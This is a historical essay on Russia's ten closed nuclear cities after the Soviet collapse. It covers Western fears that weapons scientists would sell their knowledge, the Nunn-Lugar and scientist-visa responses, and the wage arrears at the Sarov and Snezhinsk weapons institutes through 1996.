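# The collapse of the Soviet closed nuclear cities and the programmes to keep weapons scientists from selling their skills

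## How the closed nuclear cities worked before 1991

The Soviet Union developed and built its nuclear weapons in ten fenced cities that appeared on no public map. Scientists in two of them designed warheads, and factories across the ten made the nuclear material and assembled the weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Russia inherited all ten cities and could not afford them. Foreign governments then feared a brain drain. Their main concern was that people with weapons knowledge would pass it to states seeking a bomb, either by moving there or by selling advice from home. From 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and others funded civilian work for weapons scientists so that they would not need to sell their knowledge, an approach officials came to call redirection.

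### The ten cities and their work

A closed city, abbreviated ZATO in Russian law, is a fenced settlement that outsiders may enter only with official permission. Russia has had around forty, most of them military bases. The ten nuclear cities belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose Russian successor from January 1992 was the Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom.

The history of the closed cities starts in August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the Soviet leadership set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, and gave the atomic project almost unlimited access to people and materials. *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999) describes the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, as essentially the product of two sites. Ozersk made the plutonium, and Sarov designed and assembled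 the weapon. The government then added more sites, partly to build thermonuclear weapons and partly to build far more weapons of every kind. By the late 1960s it had deliberately duplicated nearly every stage of the work. By the late 1980s the whole nuclear complex, inside and outside the closed cities, had some 150 institutes and plants and employed over a million people.

The founding years and functions in the table come from Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. The resident and staff numbers are United States Department of Energy data from October 2000, which Rumyantsev and Kholodov (2003), in *Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities*, consider the best available.

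| City | Soviet code name | Founded | Weapons work | Residents, 2000 | Staff of nuclear enterprises, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | 1946 | Design; warhead assembly | 83,000 | 21,500 |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | 1957 | Design | 48,000 | 9,500 |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | 1947 | Enriched uranium until the late 1950s, then warhead assembly | 58,000 | 10,000 |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | 1952 | Warhead assembly | 33,000 | 6,400 |
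| Zarechny | Penza-19 | 1955 | Warhead assembly | 64,000 | 10,000 |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-65 | 1947 | Plutonium; nuclear components | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | 1949 | Plutonium; enriched uranium; nuclear components | 119,000 | 15,000 |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | 1950 | Plutonium | 100,000 | 8,300 |
| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | 1946 | Enriched uranium | 96,000 | 15,000 |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | 1956 | Enriched uranium | 67,000 | 10,000 |

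The two design institutes are VNIIEF, the Institute of Experimental Physics, in Sarov, and VNIITF, the Institute of Technical Physics, in Snezhinsk. VNIITF began work about a decade after VNIIEF, as a second design centre. In 1998 VNIIEF employed 18,000 to 20,000 people and VNIITF 11,000, according to *Stewards and Custodians* (Bukharin, 1999), and most of them were not designers.

The assembly plants put warheads together and took old ones apart. The last five cities in the table produced fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear weapon needs. To make highly enriched uranium, a plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 far above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the intensely radioactive fuel.

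All the usable counts of the cities' population date from after the Soviet collapse, and they differ slightly. *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities* (Bunn, Bukharin and colleagues, 1998) gives roughly 730,000 residents, of whom some 130,000 worked in the key nuclear facilities. A year later, Bukharin and colleagues gave 750,000 residents and the same 130,000 workers, about half of them in defence programmes. The Department of Energy data add up to 756,000 residents and 117,700 workers. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, cites Minatom's estimate of about 760,000 residents and about 122,000 employees in key nuclear enterprises. Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* cites a 1998 Russian newspaper's figure of 600,000 residents, which looks too low beside the others.

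Differences in who counts as a nuclear worker probably explain the spread in the workforce figures, since a deputy minister at Minatom spoke in January 1999 of about 150,000 workers in the ten cities. None of these figures is for the Soviet peak. Rumyantsev and Kholodov write that employment at the cities' nuclear facilities had halved since the early 1980s, which would put the earlier workforce above 200,000.

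### Controls and privileges

Prisoners did much of the construction of the closed cities. At least 15 camps of the Gulag, the Soviet forced-labour system, supplied workers to the sites, and together they held about 100,000 people. In *Atomized urbanism*, the historian Siddiqi (2021) argues that the closed cities also adopted the Gulag's physical isolation and evasive language.

Bukharin gives the most detailed account of how the isolation worked. Sarov's restricted area covered 232 square kilometres behind a double fence. It contained the town, a good deal of forest and several technical areas, each with its own double or triple fence and armed patrols. The authorities also marked off a belt of land outside the main fence where non-residents could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

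Workers needed a recommendation from somebody already in the programme and a background check by the KGB, the security service, to get in. New arrivals signed a pledge not to disclose anything that could help an outsider find the city, including the names of nearby rivers and lakes. Censors read all letters, and private telephone calls to the outside were forbidden. At first residents could leave only on official business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment or a family emergency. By 1954 the director of a facility could let selected workers go away on holiday, though anyone who spent the holiday inside the fence received a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957 every resident got a pass to go out for a day at any time.

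The Soviet authorities learned early that people leaving the atomic project could take its secrets with them. After the Second World War they brought German and Austrian scientists into the project, knowing that most would eventually go home. They kept the Germans away from direct weapons work, put them in separate laboratories, and imposed a two-year cooling-off period before repatriation. Even so, the returning Germans gave Western intelligence much of its first information about the project's sites, leading figures and technical direction.

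Workers in Stalin's time obeyed the rules partly out of fear, but Bukharin also credits genuine patriotism and a sense of purpose. The state also compensated them well for the inconvenience. Tikhonov (2001), in *Russia’s Nuclear and Missile Complex*, lists higher pay, generally free housing, and a much better choice of food and consumer goods than elsewhere in the country, at reasonable prices. These terms drew top graduates of the most prestigious universities. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* puts the pay supplement at 15 to 20 per cent, but this is a popular article and the figure is best treated as a rough guide. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, adds good schooling for the children and the most coveted state medals.

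The physicist Lev Altshuler, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, recalled that leading researchers in Sarov earned very large salaries for the time and that their families lacked for nothing. These researchers were an elite, and a machinist in Lesnoy, for example, may have had a different experience. Still, people in the closed cities lived better than those in ordinary Soviet towns. The advantage probably felt larger in the last Soviet years, because the surrounding regions were mostly poor and their standard of living was falling steadily. Many residents also saw the fence around their city as a benefit, and in the late 1990s they still wanted to keep it as protection against crime.

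### One employer and one paymaster

The Soviet state owned the enterprise in each closed nuclear city and was the only customer for its weapons work. Until the early 1990s the enterprise also ran much of the city's economic and social infrastructure, which the city administration later took over, according to Rumyantsev and Kholodov. A centralised supply system delivered food and goods. The cities answered to Moscow and stood largely apart from the surrounding regional governments, so they could not turn to a regional budget for support. Wages, orders, public services and the goods in the shops all depended on the same state budget.

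At the end of 2000 the nuclear enterprises employed about 28 per cent of the cities' economically active population. Most of the rest worked in schools, shops and municipal services or were unemployed, and they too relied on what the enterprises and the state spent locally.

Leaving was hard even when the rules allowed it. Bunn and colleagues observed in 1998 that the cities offered very little other work and that most residents could not afford a flat in an open city such as Moscow, where the jobs were. The fence made this worse by keeping out other employers as well as spies.

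Weapons orders were already shrinking before 1991. The Soviet Union stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1988, and between 1987 and 1992 it shut down ten of its thirteen plutonium production reactors. In 1988 the government adopted its first conversion programme, which was meant to move military plants and institutes to civilian production. The nuclear enterprises were to make products such as medical equipment, fibre optics and food-processing machinery, and to enter commercial markets in 1992 and 1993. Bukharin and colleagues judge that the programme failed, and blame too little investment, secrecy, high production costs, rigid institutions and managers who did not understand markets. Some of these problems arose because the old system had supplied the plants so well. Directors who had always received money and materials on request had never needed to find a buyer. By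 the time the plants were due to start selling, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the state budget that had paid their wages was failing.

### Who knew what

Very few of the million people in the nuclear complex could have told a foreign government how to build a bomb, because the Soviet system strictly limited what each person knew. Yakov Zeldovich, one of the senior theorists, advised the young Andrei Sakharov at Sarov in 1949 that "the less you know that doesn't concern you, the better off you'll be". Materials had code names that differed between facilities and changed from time to time. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, recalled handing over boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much plutonium they held. Even when he later became the plant's chief engineer, only the director knew the production plans.

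It helps to separate the staff by what they could have passed on:

- Warhead designers understood how a weapon works as a whole, or at least large parts of it.
- Specialists in plutonium production and uranium enrichment knew how to make the material, which is a different trade.
- Engineers and skilled workers on components and assembly knew particular processes, often very well, and little beyond them.
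- Guards, clerks, builders and teachers had little technical knowledge to sell, although some of them could get near the material.

Published estimates of the number of people with dangerous knowledge range from about 1,000 to 20,000, largely because they count different groups. CIA director Robert Gates told the United States Senate in January 1992 that one or two thousand people had the skills to design nuclear weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* cites his testimony alongside a separate estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 people with experience of plutonium production or uranium enrichment. In November 1992 the British government told Parliament that 10,000 to 15,000 scientists had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production, but that only 2,000 to 3,000 of them had access to the most sensitive information (Hansard 1992).

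Rumyantsev and Kholodov quote two of the higher estimates, which came later. In 1999, Maurizio Martellini estimated that roughly 20,000 "nuclear scientists and workers" posed a potential proliferation risk. Yuriy Fyodorov, a Russian expert, estimated in 2002 that 15,000 to 18,000 people had crucial knowledge in particular fields, but he included missile specialists, who may know nothing about warheads. The range of 15,000 to 20,000 therefore covers anyone whose expertise might help some part of a weapons programme, not just bomb designers, and Rumyantsev and Kholodov call such estimates rough.

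Counts of current staff also leave out retired staff, who still have their expertise. In the 1990s, Minatom surveyed its own needs and identified over 100 key positions and areas of expertise, including those of "critical knowledge carriers". But that list covered the whole industry, including mining and power generation, and does not show how many people could help a foreign bomb project.

The 1992 figures are more useful for estimating how many people could have explained a warhead design. The American and British estimates for the inner group nearly agree, at around 2,000. This is somewhat reassuring, though the two estimates may not be independent because allied governments share intelligence.

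### What a buyer of knowledge would still have needed

A government that hired one of those 2,000 people would still have needed fissile material to build a bomb, and making that material was the larger part of the Soviet effort. Even in 2000, when much of their work was commercial, the five cities built to produce plutonium and uranium accounted for about half of the staff in the table. A designer could tell the buyer how much material to aim for and in what form, but could not otherwise shorten the construction of an enrichment plant or a reactor.

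A weapons institute also relies on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that documents do not fully convey. Bukharin describes small teams of experts that had formed over many years around particular technical problems, where newcomers learned on the job. In 1999 he feared that Russia would lose abilities it had long had if such teams broke up. If that could happen inside an institute that still had its archives and equipment, an expert who left alone would have taken away only part of what the team could do.

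The buyer would have needed an organisation as well. Two main sites produced the Soviet bomb of 1949, but other institutes and factories, several of them under other ministries, developed detonators, the altimeter fuse and the bomb casing, and all of this work had to be coordinated. The worth of an expert therefore depended heavily on the buyer. A visiting physicist might have saved years for a state that already had a reactor or an enrichment plant, its own engineers and a stubborn technical problem, but could have done little for a state with nothing in place. Evidence on actual leaks is needed to judge whether the need for tacit knowledge limited the damage after 1991.

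The ten cities held nuclear material as well as weapons experts. A buyer who obtained stolen plutonium or enriched uranium would have avoided the hardest and most expensive step in building a bomb. The staff who handled and guarded this material drew their pay from the same state budget as the scientists.

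## Fear of a sale of weapons knowledge and the first decisions, 1991-1992

By the end of 1991 Western governments feared three kinds of loss from the Soviet nuclear complex: finished weapons, fissile material and knowledge. At first the weapons worried them most. In December Gates, the CIA director, said that the Soviet centre still had "effective" control over about 27,000 nuclear weapons but was "evaporating before our eyes", as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Five weeks later he put knowledge first. In the Senate testimony of 15 January 1992 that included his count of weapons designers, he said that "this so-called brain drain problem" concerned the United States more than a loss of materials or weapons. Many Western political, intelligence and military leaders shared his worry, and so did some of their Russian counterparts, according to Zinberg (1995), in *The Missing Link?*

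### What the warnings rested on

The main reason for alarm was a shortage of money. In February 1992 the Heritage Foundation reported that Russia was due to halve its weapons procurement that year, and that American intelligence expected research and development funds to fall by about 30 per cent. Scientists at VNIITF in Snezhinsk earned an average of 1,300 roubles a month. Even the best paid got less than $15 a month at the tourist exchange rate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*. The KGB's controls on the movement of weapons experts had also weakened, and newspapers carried many reports that Iran, Libya and other states were trying to recruit them.

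There was much less evidence that anybody had accepted an offer. Vladislav Nikitin, VNIITF's deputy director, said in February 1992 that nobody had left the institute and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He had an obvious interest in protecting the institute's reputation. But in 1995 the Western sceptics whom Zinberg describes could still argue that there was no substantiated report of a nuclear scientist defecting to a hostile country.

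Emigration statistics varied too widely to settle the matter. Zinberg cites a Russian ministry's estimate that 90,000 scientists left the country in 1991. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) cites a Russian statistical centre that counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the whole science sector between 1990 and 1993. The centre also found that only 67 of the 35,000 emigrants from all sectors in the second half of 1992 held a candidate degree, roughly equivalent to a Western doctorate, and only seven held the higher Russian doctorate. The lower count looks more credible because the centre could break it down and called the origin of the sensational figures "a mystery". Scientists who went abroad on temporary contracts may explain some of the gap.

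Even a reliable count of the scientists who emigrated would have been a poor measure of the weapons risk. Zinberg points out that if five experts go to work for Iran or Libya, it hardly matters whether 100 scientists emigrated or 100,000.

The likely buyers also differed in how much they needed Soviet weapons scientists. Gates (1992) told a House panel in March 1992 that Iran was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2000 without significant technical help from abroad (*1992 Congressional Hearings*). Iraq still had its own nuclear scientists and engineers, and chiefly lacked the plant to make fissile material. North Korea was building everything it needed to produce such material without foreign help. Of the three states' timetables, Iran's therefore depended most clearly on outside expertise, although "technical help" could mean equipment as well as people.

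Some people at the time thought the danger was overstated. The analyst Mark Kramer argued in the autumn of 1991 that the Soviet warheads were well under control, but his argument did not cover the sale of knowledge. The Heritage Foundation wanted a large aid programme but believed that some of the fear came from "deliberate hype". Its example was Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister in the Russian atomic ministry, who had warned of "hundreds of big and small Chernobyls". Mikhailov also wanted his ministry to have sole control of the American aid money, and had admitted this to an American reporter.

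The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza objected on the scientists' behalf in an April 1992 article, "Soviet Scientists: Low Pay, No Pay, Now Insults". Zinberg replies that Kapitza had in mind the few people at the very top of the profession, and that among the thousands of others in large institutes a few were likely to have worse motives. This is a fair statistical point, but in early 1992 no case of brain drain had been confirmed, and it was only a reasonable forecast from bad economic conditions.

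### The Nunn-Lugar law

Congress had already voted money for the Soviet nuclear problem by the time Gates ranked the brain drain first, but with weapons in mind. Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow just after the failed coup of August 1991, and in his later account in Russia Matters he named that trip as one of the origins of the programme. He and Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the two armed services committees, then proposed spending $1 billion on humanitarian aid and on dismantling the Soviet arms complex. They put the plan into a $291 billion defence bill but had to take it out in November. Members of both parties wanted more attention to domestic needs in hard economic times, and President George H. W. Bush did not answer Nunn and Aspin's pleas for a supporting statement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*.

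Nunn tried again with a Republican senator, Richard Lugar. They brought together a group of senators to hear Ashton Carter, a young Harvard professor, describe conditions in the disintegrating Soviet Union. The Lugar Center's *Lugar Attends Pentagon Ceremony to Mark 25th Nunn-Lugar Anniversary* says scientists were already going unpaid and fears of a sale of weapons or fissile material were growing. Carter was a main author of *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Harvard study of November 1991 on control of the Soviet arsenal. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* says the research played a significant part in convincing the senators that the matter was urgent, but leaves open how far it shaped the text of the law.

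The senators attached their amendment to an unrelated bill that was already moving through Congress. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows that the bill allowed the president to transfer tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles to NATO allies under a treaty on conventional forces. The Senate debated it on 25 November. Bush signed the law on 12 December 1991, a date that the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) commemorates.

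The new law, which began what officials later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, authorised the Pentagon to use $400 million of its own 1992 funds. This was less than half of what Nunn and Aspin had asked for, and it was permission to spend existing money, not an extra appropriation. The U.S. Department of Defense lists three purposes:

- to help destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons
- to transport and safeguard weapons on their way to destruction
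- to establish verifiable safeguards against proliferation.

Scientists' pay is not on the list, though the third purpose was loose enough to cover it, and the programme did later offer civilian work to weapons scientists. The emphasis on hardware is understandable, because 3,429 strategic warheads were outside Russia, in newly independent republics. That emphasis continued. By March 1994 the United States was committing about $76 million to Belarus, mostly to dismantle missiles, ship warheads to Russia and repair environmental damage at missile sites, according to *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1994). The people who benefited directly were trainees in export control. Belarus is an extreme case because it had missiles but no warhead design institute. Still, anyone who wanted to help scientists in 1992 had to find the money in a budget that Congress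 had approved for weapons.

### Visas for weapons scientists

Before February 1992, some American officials considered letting experts work in the West to keep them from working for Iran or Libya. A famous precedent was the United States' recruitment of German rocket scientists after 1945. A scientist who moved to America with a family would be well out of reach of most buyers, and the United States would gain a trained researcher. Eisner made this case in *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists* for émigrés already in the country who had done classified military research and were willing to take entry-level jobs.

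Congress acted on the idea by passing the *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*. The Senate passed a first version in May, the House amended it in September, and it became law on 24 October. The act covered scientists and engineers from the twelve former Soviet states and the three Baltic states who had expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields, or who were working on defence projects in those fields. They could apply for permanent residence without a job offer, and the government could treat them as having "exceptional ability in the sciences" whether or not they held an advanced degree. The act capped their number at 750, not counting spouses and children, and ran for four years.

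Applicants did not fill even this small quota. When the programme closed in October 1996, about 300 of the 750 visas were left, according to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005), so roughly 450 scientists had received one. One reason was that applicants had to document their expertise and past employment. People from secret institutes often found such papers hard to obtain, and officials found them hard to assess. The immigration service (INS) also told its offices, in the memorandum *Sunset of Soviet Scientist Classification* (1996), to deny any petition still pending on 25 October 1996. Congress revived the scheme in 2002 with a cap of 950, and the new rules replaced the old documents with a letter from the State Department vouching for the applicant.

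The 450 could have come from any of the eligible fields and countries, so probably few of them were warhead designers. The National Research Council puts the core of Russian researchers on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons at 10,000 to 20,000 people, so filling every place would have moved only a small fraction of them. Spector reported in *Emigre Soviet Scientists Remain Jobless in US Despite Experience* that émigré Soviet scientists already in the United States were struggling to find suitable work, and a much larger scheme would have run into the same problem. It would also have stripped Russia of people it needed for its own recovery.

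### Exit controls and Russia's own plans

The Soviet system had kept weapons scientists in the country by forbidding them to travel. Until 1987 VNIITF's employees could not go abroad at all. A Russian law of July 1992 on closed cities preserved the restrictions on entry and residence. But these restrictions could not control what residents of Snezhinsk did after leaving the city, and by then new, poorly guarded borders had replaced the Soviet one.

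The Heritage Foundation proposed that the CIA and the Russian security services track weapons scientists together and mount covert operations to seize those who worked for hostile states. It reasoned that harsh treatment of the first few would deter the rest. The CIA was already compiling a list of the most important experts. By 1995, Zinberg writes, an agreement between the United States and the former Soviet side provided for monitoring only several hundred nuclear scientists.

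Exit controls did sometimes work. In December 1992 Russian authorities stopped more than 50 missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. Yet the travellers already had visas, so earlier checks had either failed or been part of a trap, as *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* suggests. Sergei Karaganov, a Moscow foreign-policy specialist whom Zinberg interviewed in 1994, said that Russia controlled its nuclear experts tightly but that people just below them could leave easily, through Ukraine, Moldova and Romania to Hungary. He added that a buyer could set up a laboratory in Switzerland rather than bring a scientist home. Travel controls also could not stop a scientist from advising a foreign visitor in Moscow. They were a useful backstop, especially for the small group of designers, but they did not reduce the motive to sell.

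Foreign governments could also have left the matter to Russia. An analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the general policy of standing back the "Yellowstone option", in which outsiders would let the former Soviet Union burn and hope for the best. Standing back would have cost nothing at first, and it would have avoided adding to the alarm about a brain drain. Nikitin complained that this alarm was itself affecting his scientists and "to a certain extent" starting a brain drain.

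Russia planned to pay unemployment benefits to the thousands of workers who would lose their jobs to defence cuts. The Heritage Foundation thought this made economic sense because military projects would use more resources than benefits would. But the plan was a poor answer to proliferation, because it would have left weapons experts with a small income, no work and plenty of time, and the benefits would have come from the same failing budget as their wages.

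### Why governments chose to pay scientists in Russia

On 14 February 1992 Secretary of State James Baker became the first American admitted to VNIITF, where he addressed about 100 scientists. He told them that "outlaw regimes and terrorists" might try to exploit their situation, and that the United States and Germany were negotiating with Russia to create a clearing house for civilian research. Yevgeny Avrorin, the institute's scientific director, predicted that all his staff would stay if the institute remained open and had challenging projects. He refused payment for doing nothing, arguing that a specialist needs interesting work as well as an income. Within days Baker and President Boris Yeltsin announced a science centre, which became the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), to fund peacetime projects.

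Paying weapons scientists to stay in Russia was very cheap. The Heritage Foundation calculated that the $100,000 salary of one good American scientist could employ roughly 1,000 skilled Russian technicians. At VNIITF's average wage and the tourist exchange rate, a year's pay for all 2,000 or so people who could design a weapon would have come to about $300,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of the Nunn-Lugar money. Inflation and higher Russian demands would soon have made such sums too small, but even a hundredfold increase would have been affordable. Grants could also reach far more people than visas, and Russia had good reason to agree to them because they kept its scientists in the country.

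The long isolation of the closed cities also helped keep scientists from leaving. Families had lived in Snezhinsk for generations, and most of these scientists did not want to move to Libya or California. The Los Angeles Times suggested that this insularity might be Washington's best advantage.

The most serious objection came from officials in the Pentagon and the National Security Council, who had blocked several cooperative ventures by February 1992. They feared, among other things, that cooperation would eventually expose American military technology. Money for a weapons institute could also help keep it running, and a hostile government might later inherit it. The Heritage Foundation accepted this risk and suggested short funding periods, American managers on site and very little transfer of sensitive technology to Russia. It thought an unemployed and politically influential weapons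 elite was the greater danger to Russian democracy. Some supporters probably cared as much about stability as about the brain drain.

Payment in place made sense as a temporary measure, and its supporters expected Russia's economy to provide other work before long. Avrorin thought VNIITF could profit from industrial diamonds during 1992 and from fibre optics within two years. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, a later assessment, explains that research grants were meant to give desperate scientists a short-term income while the slower work of training them and finding business partners produced permanent civilian jobs.

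This assumption was too optimistic. The National Research Council cites estimates that Russia had close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991, while an economy of its size could sustain only 350,000 to 400,000 researchers. Most of the surplus would therefore have to leave science. Many did, usually for commercial jobs inside Russia, and by 1994 the total had fallen to between 650,000 and 750,000. The weapons institutes shrank more slowly. VNIIEF had 25,000 staff in the 1980s and still had about 20,000 in 1996.

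The foreign money was also slow to arrive. In January 1994, almost two years after Baker's visit, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the science centre plan had not yet created any scientific jobs. Until it did, the scientists had to live on what the Russian state paid them.

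## Unpaid wages in Sarov and Snezhinsk, 1992-1998

In 1992 the weapons scientists complained mainly about low pay, and from 1993 their pay was also late. In June 1993 a group of scientists in Sarov warned President Yeltsin in an open letter that the city would be close to collapse without more funding, according to The Moscow Times' *Security Falters in Decaying Atomic City*. In a letter dated 30 July, which the National Security Archive has published, the minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, told Yeltsin that staff at VNIIEF and VNIITF had not received their July salaries. The delay was still short then, but by 1996 VNIITF staff had waited five months for their pay.

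### From the state budget to the payroll

Weapons orders fell first. By 1998 Russia was producing new and replacement warheads at a tenth or less of its former rate, according to Bukharin. In some cases the government ordered less than the arsenal technically required because it had so little money. By the end of 1996 weapons design made up less than a fifth of the work at VNIIEF and VNIITF, but they still had about three-quarters of their 1980s staff, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Suicide and Resignation at Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs Symbolizes Plight of Scientists*.

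Wages were paid late because the government released far less money to the institutes than it had approved. The fall in orders had also left them with too many people, but an institute can pay wages on time from a small budget if the money arrives reliably. The National Security Archive's *Government Telegram* gives the text of a June 1995 complaint about VNIIEF from S. Sulakshin, chair of a parliamentary subcommittee on the defence industry, to the secretary of Russia's Security Council. He reported that the institute had received only 50 per cent of its authorised money by 18 June. He presumably meant half of what was due by then, since half the annual sum would have been nearly on schedule. VNIIEF had no money to pay salaries for May or the advance for June.

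In February 1998, Mikhailov told a press conference that the nuclear complex had just had its worst year ever for funding and had received half the money budgeted for it, according to Bunn and colleagues.

The government was short of cash largely because it could not collect its taxes. Russian and foreign specialists at a workshop in July 1998 heard that production had halved since 1991, that much of the country lived by barter, and that regional governors were refusing to collect taxes (Harris, 1998, *Moscow meeting on the future of the Nuclear Weapon Complexes of Russia*). Barter also reduced the value of the taxes that firms did pay. In Obninsk, an open city with a large nuclear institute, construction firms paid their taxes in building materials, and Schweitzer notes that the mayor could not use bricks and unfinished doors to pay his employees.

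When cash ran out, the government deferred the wages of employees of every kind, sometimes for months, according to Times Higher Education. *Bills drive top Russian scientist to suicide* (Reeves, 1996) put Russia's total wage arrears at about $5 billion in late 1996. In March 1997, unpaid state workers held a one-day national strike that closed schools, factories and transport. The Los Angeles Times' *Millions of Russians Protest Unpaid Wages* called it probably the broadest labour unrest since 1917.

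Yeltsin tried to put weapons scientists ahead of other state employees. A directive of February 1992 set the pay of VNIIEF's specialists at 14.6 times the minimum wage. Sulakshin complained that nobody had carried it out, and that officials were also ignoring two later presidential decrees and a government resolution on advance payments for dangerous work. He accused the Finance Ministry of blunt sabotage. But Sulakshin was an advocate for the industry, and a simpler explanation is that the ministry didn't have enough money to make all the payments it had been ordered to make.

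Directors tried to cover the shortfalls with bank loans. Vladimir Nechai, who had run VNIITF since the late 1980s, told the head of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that he had borrowed to pay his workers. This was risky because the state's money was not certain to arrive. In a year when only half of it came, the institute owed interest to a bank as well as wages to its staff. By 1998, according to Bunn and colleagues, the nuclear facilities had high-interest debts they could not repay.

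Wages were modest even when they were paid. In August 1994 a former VNIIEF physicist told The Moscow Times that scientists in Sarov earned 300,000 to 500,000 roubles a month. A diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites* put a top scientist's average salary at 300,000 roubles, then worth $143. This was about ten times the dollar value of the best salaries at VNIITF in early 1992, but Russian prices had risen enormously since. Sarov's deputy mayor admitted that wages were a month and a half late, and workers in the closed cities of Siberia and the Urals had gone four months without pay. Prices were still rising fast, so each month of delay also reduced what the wages could buy.

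### Why directors did not dismiss staff

When the directors in Sarov and Snezhinsk received only part of their budgets, they spread the money over the entire staff rather than paying fewer people properly. Bunn and colleagues explain that the directors feared a social explosion if they dismissed people. As a result, almost everyone's wages were too low and arrived irregularly.

The fear was reasonable in a city with one large employer. Somebody dismissed from VNIITF would have stayed in Snezhinsk among former colleagues, without an income. The problem was worst for older workers. Bukharin writes that people of retirement age made up about 20 per cent of VNIIEF's workforce, and that they stayed because the pensions local governments paid were small and irregular. An association of nuclear weapons unions declared that taking their jobs and salaries away, especially in the closed cities, "would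 be a crime". R. Ilkayev, VNIIEF's director in the late 1990s, thought that an extra $500 a year for each retired worker could solve the problem. This would have cost about $2 million a year for VNIIEF's staff of pension age, but the budget crisis made even that much hard to find.

Directors also had professional reasons to keep their staff. A local newspaper in Snezhinsk warned that mass resignations could leave VNIITF unable to fulfil its remaining defence orders. Schweitzer reports rumours in Moscow that the government might abandon one of the two design institutes because their work overlapped. A director who let skilled people go might have made his institute the easier one to close.

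Sharing the shortage among all staff may not have been the right policy for preventing proliferation, because the few people who could design a warhead went unpaid along with the machinists and clerks. Schweitzer found that reduced and erratic pay discouraged even the most critical and best-paid people at VNIITF, and that some joined street protests. A smaller institute could have paid its designers on time. Bunn and colleagues therefore thought that the failure to consolidate was making a leak of nuclear knowledge or material more likely.

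In the summer of 1998 the government adopted a plan to cut about 8,000 workers at VNIIEF and about 5,000 at VNIITF, roughly four in ten at each. The cuts were hard to defend until those workers had other jobs to go to, because a sudden cut would have left thousands of people with some weapons knowledge unemployed, and the state had no money to retrain or rehouse them.

### Why few people left

Two-thirds of the staff at two nuclear weapons institutes in Moscow, where scientists could change employer without moving home, reportedly left for better-paid jobs. Bunn and colleagues thought the institutes in Sarov and Snezhinsk might shrink by as much if their workers had similar opportunities. This comparison is the best evidence that circumstances, as well as loyalty, kept people in the closed cities.

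For residents of Sarov and Snezhinsk, a new job usually meant moving, and most could not afford to buy a flat in an open city. Schweitzer notes that residents of Snezhinsk also wanted to keep their rights to apartments, for themselves and for relatives. People valued the safety of the closed city too, and members of residents' extended families, particularly elderly women, were returning for it.

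The population of the closed nuclear cities rose slightly between 1996 and 1998, while many other remote regions of Russia were losing people (Brock, *Public Finance in the Closed Cities of Russia*, 2002). Registered unemployment there averaged only about 3.5 per cent in 1997, but this figure left out people who still had a post at an institute and little to do.

Most of the people who left the institutes were young. Many took commercial jobs, probably in local services, banks and factories, so they left nuclear work but stayed in the city. Avangard, the warhead assembly plant in Sarov, lost about 30 per cent of its workforce over several years. The institutes also hired almost nobody, so their staff aged quickly. The share of VNIIEF's researchers aged under 30 fell from 10.4 per cent in 1985 to 0.8 per cent in 1994, while the share of VNIITF's researchers aged over 50 rose from 29 to 55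 per cent. Staff over 50 were the least likely to start again elsewhere, and they included many of the people with the most weapons experience.

### Appeals to Moscow and the death of Vladimir Nechai

For five years after the open letter of June 1993, scientists and directors repeatedly wrote to Moscow, sometimes got a promise or a little money, and then waited again. A year after the letter, Sarov's deputy mayor said that salaries were going up but there had been no steady improvement. In June 1995, VNIIEF's staff held spontaneous rallies and appealed to the Security Council's secretary to punish the officials who had failed to carry out his orders.

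VNIITF fared worse in 1996, when its staff went unpaid from May or June, depending on the account. Its deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, told Reeves that the institute had written to Yeltsin, parliament and the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, and received no reply. That autumn VNIIEF's director, Vladimir Belugin, resigned. Scientists attributed his departure to ill health, but he had also admitted that he was frustrated with Minatom over the disintegration of the weapons laboratories.

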